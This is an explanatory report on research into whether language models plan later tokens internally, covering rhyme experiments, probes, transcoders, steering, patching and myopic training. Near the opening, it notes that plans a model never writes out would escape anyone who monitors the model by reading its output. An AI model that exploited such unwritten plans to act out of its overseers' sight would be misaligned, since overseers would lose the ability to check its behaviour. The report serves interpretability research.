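# Evidence that language models plan upcoming tokens, and what researchers mean by "concept"

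## What would it mean for a model that writes one token at a time to plan?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A sampling rule picks one piece and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. No step produces a whole sentence, but researchers who study the numbers inside these networks have found states that seem to stand for a word several places ahead. They use experiments to test whether those states amount to planning, meaning that the model sometimes settles on a later word early and chooses the words before it to fit.

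Many current models write out a plan or a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this report is about planning that they don't write out. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning explicit when the plan is part of the model's output and implicit when only the model's internal states carry it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use the term "latent planning" in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, and argue that it is worth studying because someone who monitors a model by reading its output would miss a plan that is never written down.

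Much of the evidence comes from rhymed verse. Maar and colleagues point out that rhyme is suitable because general principles predict where a rhyming word will fall and how it will sound, while the words just before it do not determine which word it will be. It is therefore fairly clear what a model would be planning if it planned.

### How a hidden state outlives the token it produced

A language model's unit of text is the token, which can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or another symbol, such as the line break at the end of a line of verse. Each token has its own position in the text. Models differ in how they divide text into tokens. Ma and Rui (2026) note in *Where's the Plan?* that Google's Gemma models treat a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models treat them as one. This difference matters because many of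 the experiments target that spot, which researchers call the newline.

For each position, the model looks up the vector, or list of numbers, assigned to the token there. Each layer in a stack then adds its output to the vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Gemma-3-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, has 62 layers and uses vectors of 5,376 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers read from it and add to it, and what a layer adds stays there unless another layer deletes it.

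A layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"). Write $x_i^l$ for the residual stream at position $i$ on entering layer $l$. Then, in a slightly expanded version of the notation that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, use in their survey of the field, and leaving out some rescaling steps as they do,

$$x_i^{l,\text{mid}} = x_i^l + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^l, \dots, x_i^l)$$

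$$x_i^{l+1} = x_i^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The MLP block at position $i$ uses only the vector at that position. The attention block also uses the vectors at earlier positions, while a mask blocks later ones. Information therefore moves between positions only through attention, and only from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

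Now suppose the model has just processed a newline and the sampling rule picks "His" as the first word of the next line. The next run adds a position for "His", but the hidden states at the newline stay the same because that position cannot attend to later tokens. Sebastian Raschka's *KV cache* explains how software makes use of this. At each position, every attention layer computes a key, which is used to calculate how much later positions attend to it, and a value, which is the content they fetch. The software stores both and reuses them for each new token instead of recomputing them. When the model reaches the end of the line, about six tokens later, attention can still fetch the original values from the newline.

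A plan can persist even though the model outputs one token at a time, because each position also leaves behind thousands of numbers at every layer, and not all of them need to concern the next token. Elhage and colleagues suspected that models often use part of the residual stream at a position to hold information about other tokens.

Later positions can use only some of what the model computes at an earlier one. Attention in layer 20 at a later position reads what the earlier position held on entering layer 20, so later positions can't read a word that first appears in the output of the top layer at the newline. That word can affect only the next token. Even when later positions can read a stored word, the model may not use it, because it computes new probabilities at each step from all the text so far, including any unlikely token that the sampling rule picked.

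### Two ways to finish a couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The model could have reached "rabbit" by improvising. It would write "His hunger was like a starving" without having chosen an ending, picking each word as a reasonable continuation of the words so far. A man who grabs a carrot is probably hungry, and a comparison is a natural way to describe hunger in verse. The rhyme would affect the choice of word only after "starving", when attention retrieves the sound of "grab it" and the topic of carrots from the first line, and "rabbit" fits both. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports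 that the company's researchers expected something like this, with one path in the network handling the meaning of the last word and a parallel path handling the rhyme.

On the planning account, some hidden state already represents "rabbit" at the newline, before the model writes "His". That state then makes "like a" more probable at the fourth word, because a comparison is a good way to introduce an animal.

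The two accounts predict the same couplet, so we can't tell from the couplet which is correct. A model that never gets stuck suggests planning, because an improviser risks reaching the last word of a line with nothing left that both rhymes and makes sense. But an improviser can often find a word that fits, because English offers many options and models have large vocabularies. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." This line rhymes and makes some sense. After examining the model's internal states, they classed it as improvisation, whereas Lindsey and colleagues concluded from Claude's internal states that Claude had planned.

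### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's hidden states. To train one, researchers collect hidden states from many texts and label each with the property, such as the word that ended the line. Ma and Rui use the simplest kind, a linear probe, which multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector and converts the result to probabilities, $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$. If the probe succeeds on examples outside its training data, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a simple readout can extract, but the model itself may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open problem, because probes detect correlations and the variable a probe finds may have no causal role.

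A probe looks for a property that the researcher named in advance. Features let researchers go in with less of an idea of what they will find. Single neurons in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train an auxiliary network, the transcoder, to imitate an MLP block with parts that are easier to label. Hanna and Ameisen give the standard form. The transcoder takes the MLP block's input $h$, computes

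$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

and predicts the block's output as $W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training keeps $z$ sparse, which means that most of its entries are zero on any given input. Each entry is a feature. To label one, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active and at the vocabulary tokens whose scores it raises most. "The rabbit feature" is thus shorthand for an entry whose strongest examples involve the word "rabbit". In a cross-layer transcoder each feature can write to several layers; the one that Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude has 30 million features. A sparse autoencoder, which Nainani and colleagues use, is a close relative that breaks an activation itself into sparse features without imitating the step from input to output. All of these are approximations to the model under study, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that their notion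 of what a feature is remains fuzzy.

The remaining tools change a hidden state and let the model continue. Steering adds a vector to the state, or turns a feature up or down. For example, Maar and colleagues average the hidden states at the end of many first lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at a single token of a new prompt. If the state at that token matters to the rhyme, a line that would have ended in an "-ick" word should now tend to end in an "-ain" word. Ablation removes something, usually by setting a feature to zero. Lindsey and colleagues often set a feature to a negative multiple of its usual value instead, which pushes the model away from the word rather than only removing support for it.

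Activation patching replaces a model's hidden state on one prompt with its hidden state from another. Ma and Rui ran a model on a verse whose first line ends "a sudden sense of fear" and saved the state at "fear". They then pasted it into a run on the same verse with "fright" instead of "fear". The prompt began the second line with "and hoped that", and the model continued it with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" rather than "fright". Some researchers also use the term "activation patching" for ablation and steering, but *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes keeping it for swaps like this one.

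*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such interventions as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for some behaviour on a specified distribution of inputs. If ablating the "rabbit" features stops "rabbit" from appearing, those features were necessary for the word in that couplet. If adding a "green" feature makes the line end in "green", the feature can produce that word when a researcher adds it, but this doesn't show that the model uses the feature that way without intervention.

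### Why predicting a later word is not enough

Much of the early work on latent planning used only the reading tools. If a probe could recover a token that the model had yet to write, researchers concluded that the model had planned it. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. From the model's hidden state at "4", a probe could learn to predict the next number, or the number ten steps on, very accurately, because "4" determines everything that comes after it. Yet the model needs no goal to print this series, because it only has to add two each time. Similarly, a probe could predict all the later tokens of a model that prints the same token forever, though that model has nothing to plan. Probes also sometimes pick up information that the model never uses.

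So Hanna and Ameisen define planning by what a representation causes. Given an input of $n$ tokens, a model engages in latent planning if it has a representation of a token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output $t$ at some position $n + k$, where $k > 1$.
2. Backward planning: the representation causes the model to output a context that licenses $t$.

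Requiring $k$ to be greater than 1 excludes the next token, which any language model has to favour internally just before writing it. The phrase "token or concept" leaves open whether the planned item is the string "rabbit", the idea of the animal, or perhaps only a sound.

Hanna and Ameisen require backward planning because a model can meet the test for forward planning just by recalling a fact early. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may well represent "Austin" by the time it has processed "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing two tokens later. That would be forward planning. But the token in between is "is", which can be predicted from "The capital of Texas" without any information about which city comes next. Unless the "Austin" representation helps produce "is", Hanna and Ameisen do not count this as planning.

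One of their test sentences is "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected continuation is "an accountant". Here the word in between depends on the later word, because "an" is right only because "accountant" begins with a vowel. A model that didn't represent the upcoming noun would do better to predict "a", which is more common. If a representation of "accountant" raises the probability of "an", the model has in effect worked back from the noun to the article. Some readers may find "planning" too strong a word for so short a distance, but this example has the structure that the definition requires, unlike the Texas sentence.

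Grammar determines which article can precede a word, but no rule as clear determines which words can lead up to a rhyme. "Like a starving" prepares for "rabbit", but it would fit "wolf" equally well, and "His hunger was" could lead to almost anything. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that how well a line prepares for its last word is hard to quantify, so they use a comparison. They steer a model towards a new rhyme and keep the line it writes, minus the last word. Then they check whether the steered model reaches the new rhyme more often from that line than from the line it wrote before steering. If it doesn't, steering did not usefully adapt the line's earlier words to the new rhyme.

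Maar and colleagues address the same difficulty by hiding the rhyme. They have a model complete a couplet, delete the first line and the final word, and have the model fill in the missing word. In one example, the remaining text is "And stood for years, enduring every", which had ended in "trick". Without the first line, the model has no rhyme to match, so if it still produces an "-ick" word more often than chance, the remaining words must make one more likely. By itself, this test measures how well a line prepares for its ending, but doesn't show why the model wrote the line that way. A line written without planning could give the same result if its topic alone suggested the word. Connecting the result to an early representation requires comparing lines that the model wrote with and without steering.

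### The same words, defined differently

Papers define "forward planning" differently, so comparing their results requires checking which definition each one uses. Maar and colleagues require only that the model create representations at earlier positions that encode properties of goal tokens at later positions. They define backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens in between, whether or not these tokens help. For planning to be successful, the representations must also play a causal part in generating the goal tokens, and the tokens in between must make the goal tokens more likely. Read literally, their definition of forward planning could include the counting model, since its state at "4" encodes later numbers. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, the model could qualify only if that state also caused those numbers.

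The word "properties" also matters because it allows a plan to specify a rhyme family, a set of words that rhyme with one another, without specifying a particular word. That seems right for verse. A hidden state at the newline might determine that the line will end in "-ight" but not whether the last word will be "light" or "night".

Nainani and colleagues wanted criteria that a largely automatic procedure could apply to any text. Their criteria concern a token under study, $y_n$, and a later token, $y_m$. For a feature at an earlier position to count as a planning feature, $y_m$ must be among the vocabulary tokens that the feature promotes most. Subtracting the feature's direction at that position and letting the model continue must also change $y_n$, change at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and remove $y_m$ from the output. In the Claude couplet, $y_n$ could be "like" and $y_m$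 could be "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, "like a starving rabbit" became "a powerful habit", which meets every criterion. "Austin" would fail the test because "is" would not change.

These criteria require only that the words in between change, not that they change to suit a different ending, so an intervention strong enough to scramble the whole line would technically pass. Nainani and colleagues account for this by giving the verdict "can't say" when steering produces nonsense. They give the same verdict when $y_m$ already occurs in the prompt, since a feature for that word might reflect the text so far.

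Ma and Rui study where in the network a plan sits, and they separate having the information from using it. A position and layer hold a planning-compatible representation if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word from the hidden state there substantially better than from the states at other positions. This comparison helps exclude models whose future output can be decoded equally well from every position. The same position and layer are a causally active planning site if patching in the hidden state from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output to that rhyme. In all but one of the models they tested, patching the newline had almost no effect on the output, even where a probe could decode the rhyme from it. A newline that attends to the last word of the first line will pick up that word's sound, but later positions may still go back to the word itself when they need a rhyme.

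But a causally active site does not prove that the model plans. Ma and Rui's definition doesn't cover the words in between, so it corresponds to Hanna and Ameisen's forward planning and leaves backward planning untested. The site's position also matters. Swapping "fright" for "fear" in the lowest layers is close to editing the prompt, so an improvising model would change its rhyme too. Just before the model outputs the rhyme word, any push towards "green" will make "green" more likely, whether or not the model planned it.

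*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) applies this point to the original Claude finding by splitting it into three claims: that an intervention works at only one position, that this position is the newline, and that features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. An effect at a single position is not enough to rule out improvisation, because that position may be the one right before the rhyme. An intervention is more informative after the rhyme cue (the word that sets the rhyme) and well before the rhyme itself. However, a plan could also form at the cue, in the middle layers, where patching cannot easily distinguish it from the cue's own sound.

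### A ladder of claims

A report of planning can mean any of the following, listed in rough order of strength with the couplet as the example.

1. Decodable: a probe can predict "rabbit" from the hidden state at the newline, and does better than suitable controls.
2. Causally used: changing that state changes whether the line ends in "rabbit".
3. Shaping earlier words: the same change replaces "like a starving" with words that lead up to the new ending.
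4. Committed to one word: from the newline on, "rabbit" is the only ending in play, and no later computation revises it.

Evidence for a lower claim does not establish the higher ones. It is also risky to infer from a failed test that the model has no plan. A linear probe may find nothing at the newline because the information is in a form that no linear readout can extract, and an intervention may have no effect because it targeted the wrong features. Jacopin acknowledges the second problem in a set of null results on small open models. The method selected features by the words they directly promote, so the steering tests would have missed a plan held in other features.

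Commitment has received the least attention as a definition of planning. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) gives the fullest version. It defines "prolepsis" as a pattern in which the model commits to an answer in early layers, particular attention heads carry that answer to the output, and no layer reverses it, even when it is wrong. The last condition is useful because it distinguishes a decision from an early preference that later steps can overturn. The paper's evidence bears less on whole lines of verse than its first version suggested. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin explained that the "planning site" in that version was the final token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme word, and renamed it the "commitment site". The definition also concerns a decision that persists through the layers of the network, whereas commitment over a line of verse would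 have to persist from one position to the next as new tokens are added.

Commitment to a later word and the shaping of earlier words can each occur without the other, so the picture of a ladder is slightly misleading here. Lindsey and colleagues found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at Claude's newline. A model in that state could steer its wording towards the stronger candidate without ruling out the other. And a model that has processed "The capital of Texas" might be fully committed to "Austin" without that affecting its choice of "is" as the next word.

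## Can later tokens be read from a model's hidden states, and what does that prove?

Researchers first tested the weakest of these claims, that a later word can be decoded. They found that hidden states hold information about tokens beyond the next one, in some settings a lot of it. It is much less clear what this shows about planning, because a probe can succeed for several reasons that don't involve a plan.

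### Training a look-ahead probe

To train a look-ahead probe, researchers run a model on many texts and save the hidden state $h_i^l$ at each position $i$ and layer $l$, along with the token $k$ positions later. They then train a separate probe for each layer and distance to predict that token from the hidden state, without changing the language model. The next token is $k=1$, so the interesting cases start at $k=2$.

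A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Always guessing the most common tokens, such as commas and "the", will sometimes be right at any distance. A bigram baseline, which predicts what usually follows a single token, is harder to beat, since it predicts "York" after "New". The hardest comparison would be with a separate predictor that reads the same text as the model. The model computes its hidden states from that text, so a good enough predictor of the model's behaviour could predict anything a probe recovers. A probe that beats the bigram baseline may show only that the hidden state summarises the context well, which we would expect of any decent language model.

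To check their work with couplets, Ma and Rui also tested ordinary text. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and trained linear probes on 1,000 of the results. A prediction counted as correct if the actual token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted tokens further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than guesses based on word frequency, in any layer of any model. With so few training passages, and only linear probes, the test may understate how far ahead the hidden states carry information about later tokens. But it gives no reason to think that models routinely represent specific words eight tokens in advance.

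How far ahead tokens can be read also depends on training. *LightMTP* (2026) compares ordinary models with models trained to predict several tokens at once. Probes generally recovered more from the multi-token models at distances of one to twenty tokens, though accuracy on the next token was often somewhat lower.

### Future Lens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked in *Future Lens* how much of the coming text a single hidden state contains. They used GPT-J-6B, a now very dated open model with six billion parameters, and trained linear probes on 100,000 tokens from the Pile. One type of probe predicted the later token directly. Another predicted the model's top-layer hidden state at a later position, then used the model's own output step to turn that state into a token. At layer 14 of 28, both types recovered the token after next about a quarter of the time. A bigram baseline recovered it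 20.1% of the time, so the linear probes did modestly better.

Pal and colleagues got better results by transplanting hidden states. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They saved the hidden state at "in" and used it to replace the hidden state, at the same layer, of the last token in an unrelated prompt such as "Tell me something about". Nothing in that prompt suggests New York, so if the model now writes "New York City", the transplanted state must have carried the information. Ordinary prompts recovered little of this information, so they also trained a prompt of ten vectors to bring it out, which raised accuracy at the best layers above 48%. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas information about the immediate next token was clearest in the top layers.

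Distance made surprisingly little difference, and the learned prompt still scored 46.9% at $k=4$. On names that span several tokens, accuracy fell from 44% at $k=2$ to 42% and then 37% at larger $k$. This differs sharply from Ma and Rui's steady decline, but the set-up probably explains much of the gap. Pal and colleagues gave the model the original run's intervening tokens before it had to produce a token four places ahead, so it already had "New York" as input when it had to produce "City". They also sampled only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours easy text. The method recovered the token after next 26% of the time where GPT-J put less than 30% of its probability on its next token, and 95% of the time where it put more than 90% there.

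A transplant shows only that the model can use the information in a new context where nothing competes with it. Although it is an intervention, it doesn't meet the causal standard that probes fail, because it doesn't show that the model used the information in the original run. There, the model could have worked out the city again from "Madison Square Garden" at later positions. Much of what these methods recover also resembles the "Austin" example. At the end of "Marty McFly from", some of GPT-J's hidden states yield "Back to the Future", which is a recalled fact about a film character, and Pal and colleagues didn't call this planning.

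### From single tokens to whole responses

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, did use the word. They argue that by the end of the prompt a model's hidden states already encode properties of its entire response. They tested six properties:

- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- the animal in a story
- the final answer to a multiple-choice question
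- whether that kind of answer would be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

For each, they trained a small neural network with one hidden layer to predict the property before the model had written anything.

For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual length of the answer and 0.82 with the actual number of maths steps. On a different set of prompts, the correlations fell to 0.64 and 0.66. The probes also predicted the other four properties better than chance. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their answers, or to name the animal in advance, the models did far worse than the probes.

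Dong and colleagues tried to prevent probes from succeeding just by detecting the first token. If a prompt lets a model answer in French or English, for example, a probe that detects the language of the first token can tell "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" without finding any plan. So they had models explain their reasoning before giving a multiple-choice answer, which kept the answer out of the first few tokens. But a probe could still rely on information in the prompt. A request for an essay will get a longer reply than a request for a definition, and a maths problem with more parts takes more steps. Anyone could make a decent guess about the reply from the prompt alone, and comparing a probe with random guessing doesn't show how much the probe improves on that guess.

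The multiple-choice result is harder to dismiss, since the model hadn't yet written the explanation that was supposed to lead to the answer. But a model might favour an answer as soon as it has processed the question, without this affecting the explanation. Dong and colleagues left the question of causal influence to later work.

Hanna and Ameisen used the story task to test whether models rely on the information a probe finds in their hidden states. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing an animal. As Dong and colleagues had found, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict the animal. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer. Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal, and copied the second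 prompt's hidden states onto the last token of the first, at all layers at once. If the model relied on the information the probe had found there, it should have switched animals.

The other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that the effect was larger in Llama-3 than in the other models, and that several features might need changing together. They replaced every layer, so the failure can't be due to choosing the wrong one. But they changed only one position, so a plan also stored elsewhere in the prompt could have survived. The model could also have improvised, choosing the animal from the opening sentence only when it reached the noun.

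They also discuss a continuation in which "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so even if the model had settled on a fox early, the words before "fox" give little sign that it prepared for one.

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, studied planning at an intermediate scale, the next paragraph. They count a model as planning at a given scale if content at that scale can be decoded from its hidden states, and concede that a complex probe might infer plans that aren't there. Most of their tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In one method, they copied the hidden states at a paragraph break into an otherwise blank prompt and let the model continue writing. In the other, they trained a linear map from those hidden states to the vectors of SONAR, a system that compresses a passage into a single vector and can turn that vector back into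 text.

Their baselines are more informative than random guessing. They gave the model a blank prompt plus the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph, and measured how closely its continuation matched that paragraph:

| What the text came from | Mean similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Hidden states copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
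| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 |
| Whole preceding text | 0.82 |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the hidden states carry about as much information about the upcoming paragraph as its first five tokens would. The hidden states need not represent those tokens themselves, because a paragraph's opening words often name its subject, and most of the recovered information was about the subject. With the SONAR method, 76% of the decoded paragraphs were at least in a field related to the original's, but only 3% matched its details, including some supporting facts. Results were weaker for outlines of whole documents.

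This helps reconcile the paragraph results with Ma and Rui's. A hidden state can indicate that a paragraph about Mayan architecture is coming without specifying its eighth word. The information also appears late. In Gemma-2-9B, text decoded from positions just before the paragraph break had a similarity of only 0.12 to the next paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the break. Pochinkov and colleagues call this behaviour myopic, and they do not establish how much the model depends on the signals they decode.

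### Predictable text is easier to probe

A probe can score highly because of the text it is tested on rather than because the model plans ahead. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applied linear probes like those in *Future Lens* to two versions of Llama 2 7B, the base model and one tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. When each model wrote its own text, the probes recovered later tokens more accurately from the tuned model.

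A probe's greater success on a tuned model does not by itself show that tuning teaches models to plan, because the tuned model also writes much more predictable text. On its own output, it gave its top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, against well below 0.7 for the base model. If each token nearly determines the next, a probe will predict later tokens more accurately whether or not the model has represented them as goals. Hanna and Ameisen's model that counts in twos is the extreme case.

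Li and colleagues also tested probes on each model using text the other had written. Probes on the base model predicted the tuned model's text better than probes on the tuned model predicted the base model's. Because the base model hadn't written the tuned model's text, its probes' success can't reflect a plan for that text.

Li and colleagues still think that the tuned models look ahead. When they sampled 100 responses to the same prompt, the tuned model repeated the same phrases in the same order, and they suggest that it follows an implicit blueprint. This is possible, but a model that gives one token a high probability at each step would also repeat the same phrases. Predictability may also partly explain why Dong and colleagues could predict response length better for tuned models than for base models. Comparing probe scores between two models, or between verse and prose, is therefore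 risky unless researchers also measure how predictable the texts are.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Even on text that is hard to predict, the model may not use the information a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this by training small networks, which turn sentences into vectors, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe trained to tell past from present tense scored 82.8% on one network trained on this data, compared with 82.9% on a network whose training data had mixed tenses.

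Much of the information came from the word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting vectors, accuracy dropped to about 63%, but this was still above chance and similar for the two networks. They also built an artificial task in which a network compared the first letters of two strings, and they inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden vectors retained less of this irrelevant information. This is a little worrying for anyone who probes current language models, whose hidden vectors contain thousands of numbers at each position.

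Information about later tokens could accumulate in the same way. This may have happened at the newlines where Ma and Rui decoded a rhyme that the model didn't seem to use. In ordinary text, a topic that helps predict the next token also narrows down the tokens after it.

### Did the probe learn the answer itself?

A probe's score may also reflect its own training more than anything the model has computed. A look-ahead probe could learn to recognise the current token and memorise what tends to come two tokens later. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Because the labels don't reflect anything the model learned about language, a probe can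 only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes look the same if judged only by accuracy on the real task. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

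By this standard, Dong and colleagues' probes deserve some suspicion, since the researchers tried hidden layers of up to 1,024 units. But performance levelled off well before that size, and the probes kept some of their accuracy on new sets of prompts, which they would not have done if they had merely memorised their training prompts.

A control task has to test for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, so they were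 picking up more than position. A look-ahead probe would need a similar control, such as one that assigns a random "future" label to each current token.

Some researchers dispute the value of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that memorisation is part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. It also argues that a more accurate probe gives a better picture of what a representation contains. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested that the probe contributed little.

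Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid training a probe to predict a target at all. They compress groups of hidden states into codes from a finite list, then count how often each pair of codes occurs together. If $Z_A$ is the code for the states before the output and $Z_B$ the code for later ones, their mutual information is

$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

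The measure is zero when the codes are independent and grows as knowing one makes the other easier to predict. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the horizon depends on the task. States before the output held information about distant tokens when the task required it, and mostly about the next token when local grammar was enough. They use the measure only for comparisons within an experiment and do not treat it as a direct measure of planning. Like a probe's accuracy, it can be high for information that the model never uses.

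### What probes are still good for

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. Dong and colleagues suggest using probes to catch likely errors before a model writes them, or to set aside computing power for long answers. Both uses require only a correlation that holds on the prompts the system will receive.

Ravichander and colleagues point out that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. If a range of good probes can't detect a word at some position, that weakens the case for a plan stored there but doesn't rule one out. Probes can also show researchers where to intervene.

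*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a probe in this last way to study the choice between "a" and "an". Kim and Lee trained a *Future Lens* map on the hidden state from which a model predicts the article. In late layers, the map's top five guesses included the word after the article about 90% of the time, far more often than at randomly chosen positions. They had also found a direction in the model's word vectors that distinguishes vowel sounds from consonant sounds, even for exceptions such as "hour" and "university". They ran the map backwards to convert this into a direction in the earlier hidden state. Changing the state along that direction flipped the article in 84 to 90% of cases at the best layers of three small models.

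Kim and Lee conclude that the models forecast the coming word and use its sound to choose the article. Their steering result is much better evidence that the models use this information than decoding alone, but they acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism through an auxiliary probe. By the late layers, the hidden state may already favour "an", which is normally followed by a vowel sound. The probe could have picked up that preference, in which case steering would change the article directly, without a forecast of the noun.

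## Why would training on the next token make a model prepare for later ones?

Probes can't show why a hidden state holds information about later tokens. The model may have stored it for later, or it may have needed the same information to predict the next token. Training could lead a model to store information for later because the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) at later positions also influences what the model learns to compute at earlier ones. This happens even though the loss at each position measures only how well the model predicted the next token.

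### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

During training, a model processes a whole passage at once and predicts the next token at every position. The loss is high where the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The training algorithm calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would alter the total loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Because later positions attend to earlier ones, the loss at a later position depends partly on the hidden states at earlier positions. If a different hidden state at the newline would have made "rabbit" easier to predict six tokens later, the gradient pushes the weights towards producing that state.

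To separate these influences, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the model's weights $\theta$. If $\ell_j$ is the expected loss at position $j$, the gradient of the total loss $\ell$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the prediction at position $i$. The terms with $j>i$, which Wu and colleagues call off-diagonal, carry the influence of later losses back to earlier positions. They can reward a model for computing something before it is needed.

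Wu and colleagues describe two ways a hidden state could become useful for later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something irrelevant to the next token because it is likely to help with later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help most with the next token also help most with later ones, so the model computes useful information for later tokens without any training pressure to prepare for them. For example, information that a paragraph is about Mayan architecture can help the model predict both the next word and one twenty words later.

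### Training without the off-diagonal gradients

To find out how much pre-caching matters, Wu and colleagues removed the off-diagonal terms. They call this myopic training, and it works as follows:

1. The model processes the passage as usual, and later positions attend to earlier ones.
2. When a position reads earlier hidden states, it reads copies that training treats as fixed numbers.
3. Each position's loss can therefore change how the model uses the earlier states, but not how it produced them.

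The result should be a set of weights $\tilde\theta$ that is optimal for immediate predictions, given the hidden states that the same weights produced at earlier positions:

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta).$$

The minimisation varies only the last copy of the weights, the one at the current position. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches such a solution under conditions that include a strongly convex loss, which real neural networks don't have. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. A small gap supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis, because it means a model can do nearly as well without pre-caching.

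They first built a task on which pre-caching should pay. At each position $n$, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)x_n.$$

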